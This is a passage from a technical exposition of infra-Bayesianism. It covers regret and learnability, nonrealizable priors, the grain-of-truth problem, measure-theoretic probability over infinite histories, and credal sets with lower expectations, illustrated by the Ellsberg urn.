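# The mathematics behind infra-Bayesianism: measure theory, convex analysis, imprecise probability and regret bounds

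## The problem infra-Bayesianism addresses and the terms it uses

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose hypotheses cannot fully describe the world they act in. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, presented it in August 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the first of a series of online posts. It grew out of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It starts from Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which an agent assigns probabilities to several descriptions of its environment, revises them by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and acts to maximise its expected reward. The strongest guarantees for such agents hold only if one of the descriptions is exactly right, and Kosoy and Appel wanted guarantees that hold when none of them is.

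### Agents, environments and regret

At each time step an agent chooses an action from a finite set $A$ and then receives an observation from a finite set $O$. A *history* is a finite sequence of action-observation pairs, an element of $(A\times O)^*$. A *destiny* is an infinite sequence of these pairs, an element of $(A\times O)^\omega$. A *policy* $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a\mid h)$ to each next action $a$ after every history $h$. An *environment* $\mu$ assigns a probability $\mu(o\mid h,a)$ to each next observation $o$ after every history $h$ and action $a$.

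Brittany Gelb (2025), in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, describes a bird facing three levers that release seeds with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. If the bird tosses a fair coin to choose between the first two levers, the history "lever 1, no seeds" has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The probabilities of longer histories are calculated by multiplying in the same way, so a policy and an environment together determine a probability distribution $\mu^\pi$ over destinies. In this example the levers' probabilities don't depend on the bird's earlier choices, but the definition allows them to. For example, a lever might release seeds only if the bird did not press it last time.

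Suppose each step brings a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The agent's total reward is

$$U_\gamma=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The factor $1-\gamma$ in front keeps the total between 0 and 1. An agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is patient. The *regret* of a policy is its shortfall from the best that an agent who knew the environment could expect:

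$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,\gamma)=\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\mu^{\pi'}}[U_\gamma]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu^{\pi}}[U_\gamma].$$

A class of environments is *learnable* if there is a family of policies, one for each $\gamma$, whose regret goes to zero in every environment of the class as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The limit matters because an agent takes time and loses reward while finding out which environment it is in, and that loss is negligible only for a patient agent, one with $\gamma$ close to 1.

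Some very small classes are not learnable. Gelb borrows an example with two environments from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In the first environment, going left on the first move leads to heaven (reward 1 forever) and going right leads to hell (reward 0 forever). In the second, the directions are swapped. A policy that starts by going right with probability $p$ has regret $p$ in the first environment and $1-p$ in the second. These add up to 1, so the regret is at least 1/2 in one of the environments, however patient the agent is. The wrong first move is a *trap*, an action whose bad consequences no later action can undo.

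A *prior* assigns a probability to each environment in the agent's class, and a Bayes-optimal policy maximises expected reward averaged over the prior. Gelb proves that if a countable class is learnable, then Bayes-optimal policies learn it under any prior that gives every member positive probability. The theorem does not cover environments outside the class. A learning problem is *realizable* if the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses (for a Bayesian, if the prior gives it positive probability), and nonrealizable otherwise.

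### What happens when the truth is missing

Consider an agent with two hypotheses about a coin: it lands heads with probability 0.4, or with probability 0.8, independently on each toss. The agent starts out thinking them equally likely. In fact the tosses alternate strictly, heads, tails, heads, tails. After 20 tosses the agent has seen ten of each, and the odds in favour of the first coin are

$$\left(\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{0.8\times 0.2}\right)^{10}=1.5^{10}\approx 58 .$$

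The agent is about 98% sure of a false hypothesis. It puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.41, when heads is certain. More data will not help, since both hypotheses treat the tosses as independent and the agent has no others. Suppose it earns 1 for each correct guess. From the eleventh toss on, it always guesses tails and is right every second time, while anyone who had noticed the pattern would always be right, so its average regret per toss approaches 1/2.

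This could not have happened if the prior had included the truth. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins shows that a Bayesian's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, at least for the policy the agent follows. The agent may stay wrong about what would have happened under other policies.

A misspecified prior sometimes does only modest harm. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes an agent that starts by considering every bias of the coin equally likely. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of heads next at $(k+1)/(n+2)$. On strictly alternating tosses this tends to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best approximation in the class. Gelb then considers a sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, in which the share of heads keeps swinging between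 about 1/3 and 2/3. At the end of each block the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that will not occur at all in the next block. It favours the wrong side for roughly the first third of every block, and because the blocks keep doubling, it never reaches a good approximation.

### Why the truth cannot simply be added

Adding the missing pattern to the prior solves the problem for coins, but an agent in the real world can't do the same because it is part of the world it models. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that such an agent has to rely on models that fit inside that world.

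In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave two reasons why an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself. The first is a paradox of self-reference, since an agent that could see a prediction of its own next action could do the opposite. The second is that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent as a whole, and the agent's hypothesis space therefore cannot contain a full model of itself. The result is what Kosoy calls a "dogmatic belief", in which a Bayesian agent assigns probability one to the false claim that the world is easy to compute.

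One reader of Gelb's post doubted that this always matters. Suppose a function assigns a number to each graph, and the learner knows only that the number is either the size of the largest set of mutually connected points or the size of the largest set of mutually unconnected ones. Both are infeasible to compute in general, but the learner can tell which it is by querying a single graph in which every point is connected to every other. The answer will be the number of points in the first case and 1 in the second. So a learner can identify a process that it could not feasibly simulate. Kosoy accepted the example but called such cases contrived. She finds it implausible that a class of hypotheses that people can actually write down, and that an agent can feasibly learn, would also contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right, though it is a judgement about plausibility and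 not a theorem.

The difficulty is greatest when the environment contains other learners. Game theorists say that a player's prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability to what the other players do, which is a form of realizability. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that realizability is a convenient assumption for a single agent but is hard to satisfy at all among several players. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy comes from some class $H$, and each works out a good strategy against everything in $H$. That strategy has to anticipate every member of $H$, and it may well not be a member itself. If it isn't, at least one of the two faces a nonrealizable problem, as Kosoy and Pathak observe in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). The *grain-of-truth problem*, which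 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993, is to find a reasonably rich class that contains its own best responses.

Sources disagree about whether the problem has been solved. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) constructed a class of policies that contains every computable policy along with the Bayes-optimal ones. They used a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs that can themselves consult it. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), a team that includes two of the three 2016 authors, found that the earlier paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own version of the problem. They supplied one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Their strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a computer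 can approximate them ever more closely but cannot determine how close it is at any point.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Google, goes further in the same direction. It uses ordinary Bayesianism, but each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Reflective oracles again ensure that the grain-of-truth condition holds.

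In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy objects that there are many reflective oracles and all the agents must use the same one, as if a single designer had made them compatible. Kosoy and Pathak still list the problem as open in October 2026, because they want a class that is general and natural. The oracle results remain valid as existence proofs, but they do not show how strangers could separately build compatible agents that run on ordinary computers.

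### Betting against a better predictor

Gelb turns the problem into a thought experiment called Dutch-booking Bayesians, after the Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together lose money. Two yes-no questions have independent answers, each yes with probability 1/2. A powerful predictor, Omega, chooses which question to ask. The other player may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins 1.10 dollars and a wrong one loses 1 dollar.

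Bob is a Bayesian. He has a single joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice of question, and he assumes that his bets don't influence any of these. Whatever the distribution, he will choose to bet, because whichever question comes up, he considers one of the answers at least 50% likely and expects a bet on it to earn at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 dollars. But Omega knows the answers and can foresee Bob's bets. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks him one that he will get wrong. His actual expected return is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 dollars a round.

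Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, holds as her belief the set of all distributions that Bob might have held, with every possible way for Omega to choose the question. She values each option by its worst case over this set. Suppose she plans to answer yes to both questions. The set contains a distribution in which Omega asks about a "no" whenever there is one, and under it she too expects to lose 0.475 dollars. For every other plan, the set also contains a distribution under which she expects to lose money. Declining is worth zero under every distribution, so Ingrid declines.

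A strict Dutch book makes the loss certain, but Bob wins one round in four, so his ruin is certain only in the long run. Gelb grants that Bob could also avoid the losses by dropping the assumption that his bet makes no difference and believing that the world somehow arranges itself against his answers. This would save him money, but it would require an odd picture of cause and effect. The argument also needs bets that Omega can foresee. If Ingrid could base her bets on the toss of a coin hidden from Omega, she would win half the time whatever the question and make 0.05 dollars a round on average, which is better than declining. Appel and Kosoy rule out such coins in the 2020 posts by using only deterministic policies. One of their reasons is that a randomising policy presupposes a source of random bits that the rest of the world can never read.

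Omega is an extreme case of a common situation, in which others anticipate an agent's behavior or adapt to it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) mentions self-driving cars whose style human drivers come to anticipate, and recommendation systems whose users adapt to them.

### The proposal and what its authors hope for

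Learning theory's earlier approach to nonrealizable problems is *agnostic* learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and requires the learner only to do about as well as the best strategy in some fixed class. It works in simple settings, but according to Kosoy and Pathak, it usually needs an impossible amount of data in reinforcement learning.

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis doesn't have to describe a complete environment; it can state some property of the world and leave the rest open (later writings call it a *law*). Appel and Kosoy give the example of a stream of bits in which every other bit is 0. The bits in between may follow any pattern, including one that no computer could generate. The hypothesis is represented by the set of all probability distributions that have the property, which in the simplest case is a credal set. To evaluate a policy, the agent imagines an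 adversary, Murphy, who fills in everything the hypothesis leaves open in the way that is worst for the agent. The agent prefers the policy with the best worst case, which is the maximin rule. It has a prior over many such hypotheses and learns which of them hold. Regret is measured against what the agent could have secured had it known the true hypothesis but not Murphy's choices.

Infra-Bayesianism still requires a weaker form of realizability, in which at least one of the agent's hypotheses has to be true. But a hypothesis such as "every other bit is 0" can be true of a world far too complicated for the agent to model.

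Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked why one would not put an ordinary prior over all the distributions in the set. Kosoy answered that the average of those distributions is a single distribution. It makes definite predictions about the bits in between, so an ordinary prior cannot leave them open. Any average that the agent can compute also treats those bits as computationally simple again.

Kosoy and Appel say that Kosoy supplied almost all the ideas and theorems in the 2020 posts, while Appel filled in the proofs and did the writing. The work belongs to Kosoy's *learning-theoretic agenda*, a programme for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. The agenda starts from AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which weights all computable environments by their simplicity and maximises expected reward. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists many shortcomings of AIXI, and nonrealizability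 is only one of them. No computer can run AIXI, and its goals can refer only to its own observations. Its class of environments is full of traps and does not include worlds that contain another AIXI. Kosoy also complains there that people often mistake infra-Bayesianism for the whole agenda.

The agenda aims for a theory in which one could prove, under stated assumptions, that a particular AI design is aligned. Kosoy compares this to cryptography. A protocol's security proof does not protect a user whose password is a birthday, but it reduces the question of whether the system is safe to whether the assumptions hold. Kosoy also expects theory to show how far experimental results carry over to larger and different systems, which experiments alone cannot show. In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that the solution would arrive in time.

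The theory draws on measure-theoretic probability, imprecise probability with the convex analysis that supports it, and the theory of regret bounds. Kosoy told AXRP that the basic idea of replacing a single distribution with a convex set of distributions came from imprecise probability, which Kosoy had read very little about at the time. Infra-Bayesianism added a connection to reinforcement learning and a more general kind of set, which an agent could update without contradicting its earlier plans.

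## Probability over infinite histories, the tools of 1933 to 1956

The probability of any finite history is the product of the probabilities of its successive actions and observations. A theory of lifelong learning also requires probabilities for destinies, because it deals with quantities that depend on the whole future. The discounted total $U_\gamma$ is a sum over infinitely many steps, and the hypothesis "every other bit is 0" is a claim about the whole infinite sequence. A cutoff at some large step $N$ would not suffice, because learnability concerns increasingly patient agents, and any fixed $N$ would eventually be too early for them.

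Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its modern axioms in 1933, regarded the infinite case as an idealisation. He wrote that any observable random process has only finitely many distinguishable outcomes, so the one axiom that matters only for infinite models has hardly any empirical meaning. He adopted the axiom because it had proved useful.

### Events that depend on finitely many steps

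When someone tosses a fair coin forever, any particular infinite sequence of results has probability at most $2^{-n}$ for every $n$, so its probability is zero. The probability of an event therefore can't be the sum of the probabilities of the sequences in it, and the construction has to start from sets of destinies instead.

The simplest such sets are *cylinder sets*. For a history $h$, the cylinder $[h]$ contains every destiny that begins with $h$. If $h$ consists of the pairs $(a_0,o_0),\dots,(a_{n-1},o_{n-1})$, and $h_t$ stands for its first $t$ pairs, then a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\mu$ give it the probability

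$$\mu^\pi([h])=\prod_{t=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,\mu(o_t\mid h_t,a_t).$$

For Gelb's bird, the cylinder of "lever 1, no seeds" has probability 0.05. Finite unions of such cylinders also count as cylinder sets, which are the events whose truth depends on a fixed number of steps.

Many interesting events, such as "the bird gets seeds at least once" or "the bird tries lever 3 infinitely often", are not of this kind. To include them, we take the smallest collection of sets that contains all the cylinders and is closed under complements and countable unions. A collection closed in this way is a *σ-algebra*. The first event is a countable union of cylinders. The second occurs when, for every $n$, the bird tries lever 3 at some time after step $n$, so it is a countable intersection of countable unions of cylinders.

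Not every set of destinies can be given a probability, even for a fair coin, by an argument that goes back to Giuseppe Vitali in 1905. Put two infinite sequences of tosses in the same class if they differ in only finitely many places, and let $S$ contain one sequence from each class. Flipping the same finite set of tosses in every sequence of $S$ gives a copy of $S$, which should have the same probability. There are countably many such copies, they do not overlap, and together they contain every sequence. Their probabilities should therefore add up to 1, but the total is zero if $S$ has probability zero and infinite if $S$ has positive probability.

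This argument uses *countable additivity*, the requirement that the probability of a countable union of disjoint events equal the sum of their probabilities. A *probability measure* is a nonnegative, countably additive function on a σ-algebra that gives the whole space the value 1. Kolmogorov stated countable additivity in an equivalent form: if events satisfy $A_1\supseteq A_2\supseteq\cdots$ and no point belongs to all of them, then the probability of $A_n$ tends to zero.

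### From cylinders to one measure on destinies

By Constantin Carathéodory's extension theorem, a finitely additive assignment of probabilities to the cylinder sets extends uniquely to the whole σ-algebra if it meets the condition on shrinking events.

The condition holds automatically when there are finitely many actions and observations. Suppose $A_1\supseteq A_2\supseteq\cdots$ are nonempty cylinder sets, and pick a destiny $x_n$ from each. There are only finitely many possible first pairs, so infinitely many of the $x_n$ share one. Among those, infinitely many also share a second pair, and so on. The destiny made of these shared pairs belongs to every $A_n$, because membership in $A_n$ depends on only finitely many steps. So if no destiny belongs to all the sets, one of them must be empty and have probability zero. In the setting of the 2020 posts, each policy and environment therefore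 fix exactly one measure $\mu^\pi$ on destinies.

The argument requires finitely many possible first pairs, so it fails if an observation can be any real number. Kolmogorov's extension theorem of 1933 covers this case. Given a probability distribution for every finite group of coordinates, it extends them all to a single measure, provided they agree wherever they overlap. The proof replaces each event with a slightly smaller one built from closed, bounded sets, for which a similar selection of shared limits works. Percy Daniell had proved a closely related result in 1919. In 1948 Erik Sparre Andersen and Børge Jessen found a consistent family of distributions on more general spaces that no single measure extends, so the theorem needs some assumption about the spaces.

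Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea showed in 1949 that one can drop all assumptions about the spaces if the distributions are built step by step from *kernels*. A kernel assigns to each possible past a probability distribution over the next item, and this distribution depends measurably on the past. Policies and environments are both kernels.

Marion (2025) sets out the proof in *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*. It starts with shrinking cylinder sets $A_n$ that all have probability at least some $\varepsilon>0$. The probability of $A_n$ is the average, over the first item $x_1$, of its conditional probability given $x_1$. For each $x_1$, these conditional probabilities fall towards a limit as $n$ grows. The average of the limits is still at least $\varepsilon$, so the limit is at least $\varepsilon$ for some $x_1$. With that $x_1$ fixed, the same argument gives an $x_2$, then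 an $x_3$, and so on. Once the choices cover all the steps on which $A_n$ depends, its conditional probability is either 0 or 1, and it must be 1 because it is at least $\varepsilon$. The chosen sequence therefore lies in every $A_n$. It follows that shrinking cylinder sets with nothing in common have probabilities that tend to zero, as the condition requires.

Marion wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) applies the theorem to learners that search a continuum of options, such as the points of a sphere. A policy and an environment again produce one measure on infinite histories, but the argument from finitely many pairs no longer applies.

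Marion's version also shows that the expected value of any integrable quantity, given the first $b$ steps, can be computed by starting from those steps and applying the same kernels from there on. An agent's expected reward at the outset is thus the average of its expected rewards after each possible history of length $b$. Ordinary expected-reward maximisers are therefore dynamically consistent, meaning that if a plan could be improved after some history of positive probability, it could have been improved from the start. This property doesn't automatically carry over to sets of distributions.

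### Which destinies are close together

Limits and continuity require a notion of closeness. We define the distance between two destinies that first differ at step $n$, counting from 0, as $2^{-n}$. Destinies that differ at step 0 are at distance 1, and those that agree for the first ten steps are at most 1/1024 apart. A sequence of destinies converges to $x$ if, for every $n$, its members eventually agree with $x$ on the first $n$ steps. This distance gives the *product topology*, whose open sets are the unions of cylinders. Replacing 2 by another base greater than 1 changes the distances but not which sequences converge.

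A metric space is *compact* if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. The selection of shared pairs described above proves that the space of destinies is compact when there are finitely many actions and observations. Gelb obtains the same result from Tychonoff's theorem (any product of compact spaces is compact). Compactness is useful in optimisation because a continuous real-valued function on a nonempty compact space has a maximum and a minimum.

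Discounted reward is such a function. Suppose that the reward at each step depends only on the history up to and including that step. Two destinies that agree for $n$ steps have the same rewards so far, and later rewards can differ by at most 1 each, so their totals differ by at most

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=n}^{\infty}\gamma^t=\gamma^n .$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, the first 44 steps determine the total to within 1 percent of its range, since $0.9^{44}\approx 0.0097$. The same precision requires 459 steps at $\gamma=0.99$ and 4,603 at $\gamma=0.999$. The total is continuous for every $\gamma$ below 1, but the number of steps needed grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

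Long-run average reward, by contrast, is discontinuous. Let $x_k$ be a destiny with reward 1 for the first $k$ steps and 0 afterwards. As $k$ grows, these destinies converge to one with reward 1 forever. Each $x_k$ has long-run average 0, but the limit has average 1. The rewards in any finite number of steps do not constrain the average. The average may also not exist, as with the share of heads in Gelb's coin sequence with doubling blocks.

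This can leave an agent with no best policy. Suppose an agent may wait, at reward 0, or cash in once. If it cashes in at step $n\geq 1$, it receives $1-1/n$ at that step and every later one; if it cashes in at step 0, it receives nothing. Under average reward, cashing in one step later is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets 0. Under discounting, cashing in at step $n$ is worth $\gamma^n(1-1/n)$, and at $\gamma=0.9$ the best choice is step 4, worth about 0.49.

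Control theory has the same divide between discounting and long-run averages. Yüksel (2023) treats a truncated memory as a coarse version of an infinite one to show that controllers with a finite window of memory are nearly optimal under discounting. For long-run averages, Yüksel has to give separate conditions for an optimum to exist.

### Why an optimal policy exists

Policies also form a compact space, which *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* shows using Tychonoff's theorem. The theorem applies because a policy is a list of probability distributions over actions, one for each history. Two policies are close if they behave almost alike on all short histories.

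It remains to show that expected discounted reward depends continuously on the policy. If two deterministic policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ choose the same actions after every history shorter than $n$, then in any environment every history of length $n$ has the same probability under both. Their expected totals can therefore differ only through rewards from step $n$ onward, and by at most $\gamma^n$. For policies that randomise, Gelb's *Proof Section to An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* truncates the reward at a finite horizon, compares the two policies on the truncated reward, and bounds the truncation error for each. A continuous function on a compact space has a maximum, so every environment has an optimal policy.

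Gelb adds that some deterministic policy is always among the optimal ones. The published argument assumes that there are only countably many deterministic policies, and so treats a randomising policy as a countable mixture of them. With two or more actions and an infinite horizon there are uncountably many, but the conclusion still holds. The agent could instead draw its action for each history in advance, independently of the others. An extension theorem gives a probability measure for all these draws together, and each complete set of draws is a deterministic policy. The randomising policy's expected reward is the average of the expected rewards of these deterministic policies, so at least one of them has an expected reward at least as high.

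That reasoning holds only for a single fixed environment. When Murphy may choose among several environments, a mixture can have a better worst case than any of its members, as in Ingrid's bets on a coin hidden from Omega.

### When two beliefs are close

Infra-Bayesianism works with sets of measures, which are easier to handle when measures are treated as vectors. A finite *signed measure* is a countably additive function on a σ-algebra whose values may be negative. Adding finite signed measures or multiplying them by real numbers gives finite signed measures, so they form a vector space. For example, subtracting the distribution of the bird's second lever from that of its first leaves +0.4 on "seeds" and −0.4 on "no seeds". Every signed measure can be written in exactly one way as a positive part minus a negative part, with the two parts concentrated on disjoint sets. The probability measures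 form a convex set within this space because any weighted average of two of them is also a probability measure.

A natural way to compare two probability measures is by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. This is too strict for infinite sequences. If one coin lands heads with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51, then by the law of large numbers, the event "the long-run share of heads is exactly one half" has probability 1 for the first coin and 0 for the second. Their total variation distance is therefore 1, the greatest possible, even though nobody could confidently tell the coins apart after a hundred tosses.

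More sequences of measures converge in the *weak topology* than in total variation. Measures $m_k$ converge weakly to $m$ if $\int f\,dm_k$ converges to $\int f\,dm$ for every bounded continuous function $f$. Textbooks on functional analysis usually call this weak-* convergence when the space is compact. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025), which studies credal sets under repeated updating, uses the same notion. Probability measures on destinies converge weakly exactly when the probability of every cylinder converges to its probability under the limit measure. Two environments that behave identically for a billion steps and then differ are close in the weak topology, even if their total variation distance is 1. This suits an agent that discounts and whose hypotheses are only approximately right.

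The *Kantorovich-Rubinstein metric*, also called the Wasserstein metric, turns this closeness into a number:

$$d_{KR}(P,Q)=\sup_f\left|\int f\,dP-\int f\,dQ\right| ,$$

where $f$ ranges over the functions that satisfy $|f(x)-f(y)|\le d(x,y)$ for all $x$ and $y$. Equivalently, it is the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn $P$ into $Q$. For the two coins, one can pair up the tosses so that each pair differs with probability 0.01. The average distance between the two sequences is then

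$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}0.01\times 0.99^n\times 2^{-n}\approx 0.0198 ,$$

so the metric puts the coins less than 0.02 apart.

For probability measures on a compact space, convergence in this metric is equivalent to weak convergence. Cédric Villani's textbook *Optimal Transport* (2009) proves this in greater generality. The equivalence does not extend to all signed measures, because a sequence of them can converge in the metric while the positive and negative parts of its terms grow without bound. Infra-Bayesian constructions that use signed measures therefore rely on the weak topology instead of the metric.

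### Worst cases that exist, and some that do not

A family of probability measures is *tight* if for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is one compact set to which every member of the family gives probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Yuri Prokhorov proved in 1956 that on a complete separable metric space, a family is tight exactly when every sequence in it has a weakly convergent subsequence (Prokhorov's theorem). If the space is itself compact, every family is tight, because the whole space can serve as the compact set. The probability measures on destinies therefore form a compact space, and so does any closed subset, including every credal set.

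Gelb's *Proof Section to An Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* uses this to show that Murphy's worst choice exists for any continuous reward function, a fact maximin reasoning relies on. Expected reward for such a function depends continuously on the distribution, and a credal set is compact, so the lower expectation is a true minimum, attained by some distribution in the set.

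A maximin policy exists as well. For a law generated by a set of environments, if two deterministic policies agree on all histories shorter than $n$, their expected rewards differ by at most $\gamma^n$ in every environment of the set. Their worst-case expected rewards therefore also differ by at most $\gamma^n$, so the worst case is a continuous function of the policy. It has a maximum because the deterministic policies form a compact space. Gelb proves a more general result that allows the reward function to vary continuously with the policy. In the proof, Gelb measures the distance between two credal sets by how far a point of either set can lie from the nearest point of the other.

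Without compactness these guarantees can fail. Suppose an observation can be any positive integer, and let $\delta_n$ be the measure that gives probability 1 to the integer $n$. The sequence $\delta_1,\delta_2,\delta_3,\dots$ has no weakly convergent subsequence. A limit would have to give each integer $k$ probability zero, since $\delta_n$ does so for every $n>k$. By countable additivity its total would then be zero, but a limit of probability measures must have total 1. The family is not tight, because only finite sets of integers are compact, and $\delta_n$ gives any finite set probability zero once $n$ is large enough.

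Suppose the reward is $1/n$ when the observation is $n$, and the belief is the set of all distributions over the positive integers. This set is closed and convex, and the greatest lower bound on expected reward is zero. But every distribution in the set gives a positive expected reward, so Murphy can always lower it further and has no worst choice. Infinite action sets create a similar problem for the agent. If naming the integer $n$ earns $1-1/n$, there is no best integer to name. Finite sets of actions and observations rule out both problems, though later infra-Bayesian posts allow some non-compact spaces under extra conditions.

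### Measures as functionals

One can also describe a probability measure by the expected values it gives to reward functions. Let $C(X)$ be the vector space of continuous real-valued functions on a compact metric space $X$, with the size of a function measured by its largest absolute value. A *linear functional* on $C(X)$ assigns a number $L(f)$ to each function $f$ so that $L(af+bg)=aL(f)+bL(g)$. Integration against a finite signed measure is a continuous linear functional, and by the Riesz representation theorem every continuous linear functional on $C(X)$ has this form for exactly one such measure. Frigyes Riesz proved this for an interval in 1909, and by 1941 Andrey Markov and Shizuo Kakutani had extended it to general compact spaces. The probability measures correspond to the functionals that assign nonnegative values to nonnegative functions and the value 1 to the constant function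 1.

For probability measures on destinies, the theorem follows from the extension argument. The function that equals 1 on a cylinder $[h]$ and 0 elsewhere is continuous, because destinies that are close enough together are either both in $[h]$ or both outside it. We define the probability of $[h]$ as the value of $L$ on this function. Linearity makes these probabilities additive, and with finitely many actions and observations, additivity on cylinders is enough to determine a measure. Integration against that measure agrees with $L$ on every function that depends on finitely many steps. These functions approximate every continuous function arbitrarily closely, so integration agrees with $L$ on all continuous functions.

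Compactness matters here too. On the positive integers, the rule "take the limit of $f(n)$ as $n$ grows" is linear on the functions that have a limit, and the axiom of choice lets us extend it to a linear, nonnegative rule on all bounded functions. The extension gives the constant 1 the value 1 and the indicator of each single integer the value 0, which no countably additive measure can do.

The Riesz theorem translates statements about sets of measures into statements about expected values. Each distribution in a credal set gives a linear functional, and the lower expectation of a reward function is the smallest value these functionals take on it. It is concave (and generally not linear), meaning that the lower expectation of a mixture of two reward functions is at least the same mixture of their lower expectations. The duality for infradistributions builds on this correspondence between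 sets of measures and expected values.

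## Sets of probabilities as beliefs, 1961 to 2003

An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. A player chooses between a bet that pays 1 if the ball is red and a bet that pays 1 if it is black. The player then chooses between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". Most people take red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second.

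In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) observed that no probabilities can explain this pattern, even approximately. Anyone who chooses red because they think it more likely than black must also think "red or yellow" more likely than "black or yellow", since yellow adds the same probability to both. The pattern violates the axioms from which Leonard Savage had derived subjective probabilities in 1954. Ellsberg put such questions to leading decision theorists, and several, including Savage, violated the axioms and kept their choices after reflection.

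A set of distributions does explain the choices. The player knows only that the probabilities of red, black and yellow are $(\tfrac13,\lambda,\tfrac23-\lambda)$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 2/3.

| Bet | Expected payoff | Lower expectation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | $\lambda$ | 0 |
| Red or yellow | $1-\lambda$ | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Maximin picks red and then "black or yellow", as most people do. A rule based only on the worst payoff would rank all four bets equally, because each can pay nothing.

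Ellsberg's own rule averaged the worst case with a best estimate, and he considered the minority who prefer the unknown colours just as reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports a rival explanation for the urn choices by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein. In everyday life, a person who offers a bet often has some advantage, so people may assume out of habit that someone can rig the urn. An ordinary Bayesian with that suspicion could make the same choices.

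### Credal sets and lower expectations

The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the term *credal set* in the 1970s. He distinguished a person who has a definite probability but can't state it exactly from one whose belief is itself indeterminate. Only the second kind of belief explains people's choices about the urn, because no single probability fits those choices, even one a person can't state.

Levi also argued that credal sets should be convex, but a convex set cannot express the belief that two events are independent with an unknown common probability. Suppose one distribution makes the events independent with probability 1/3 each, and another makes them independent with probability 2/3 each. Their average gives each event probability 1/2 but gives both together 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence would require. Adding such averages to the set does not affect maximin decisions if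 each option has a fixed payoff for each outcome. The expected payoff under an average of two distributions lies between the expected payoffs under the two, so the minimum stays the same.

Let $K$ be a credal set over finitely many outcomes, and call a function $f$ from outcomes to payoffs a *gamble*. The lower expectation $\underline{E}(f)=\min_{p\in K}\mathbb{E}_p[f]$ has these properties:

- It is monotone: if $f\le g$ for every outcome, then $\underline{E}(f)\le\underline{E}(g)$.
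- It is superadditive: $\underline{E}(f+g)\ge\underline{E}(f)+\underline{E}(g)$.
- It is positively homogeneous: $\underline{E}(cf)=c\,\underline{E}(f)$ for every number $c\ge 0$.
- It shifts with constants: $\underline{E}(f+c)=\underline{E}(f)+c$ for every number $c$.

Superadditivity holds because Murphy can pick a different worst distribution for each gamble when they are valued separately, but must pick a single one for their sum. In the urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0, while a bet on "black or yellow" is worth 2/3.

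Conversely, every functional $L$ with these four properties is the lower expectation of exactly one credal set, namely

$$K=\{p:\ \mathbb{E}_p[f]\ge L(f)\ \text{for every gamble } f\}.$$

To see why, treat a gamble over $n$ outcomes as a point in $n$-dimensional space. Superadditivity and homogeneity make $L$ concave, so at any gamble $g$ some plane touches the graph of $L$ and never goes below it. That is, there is a vector $p$ with

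$$L(f)\le L(g)+p\cdot(f-g)\quad\text{for every } f.$$

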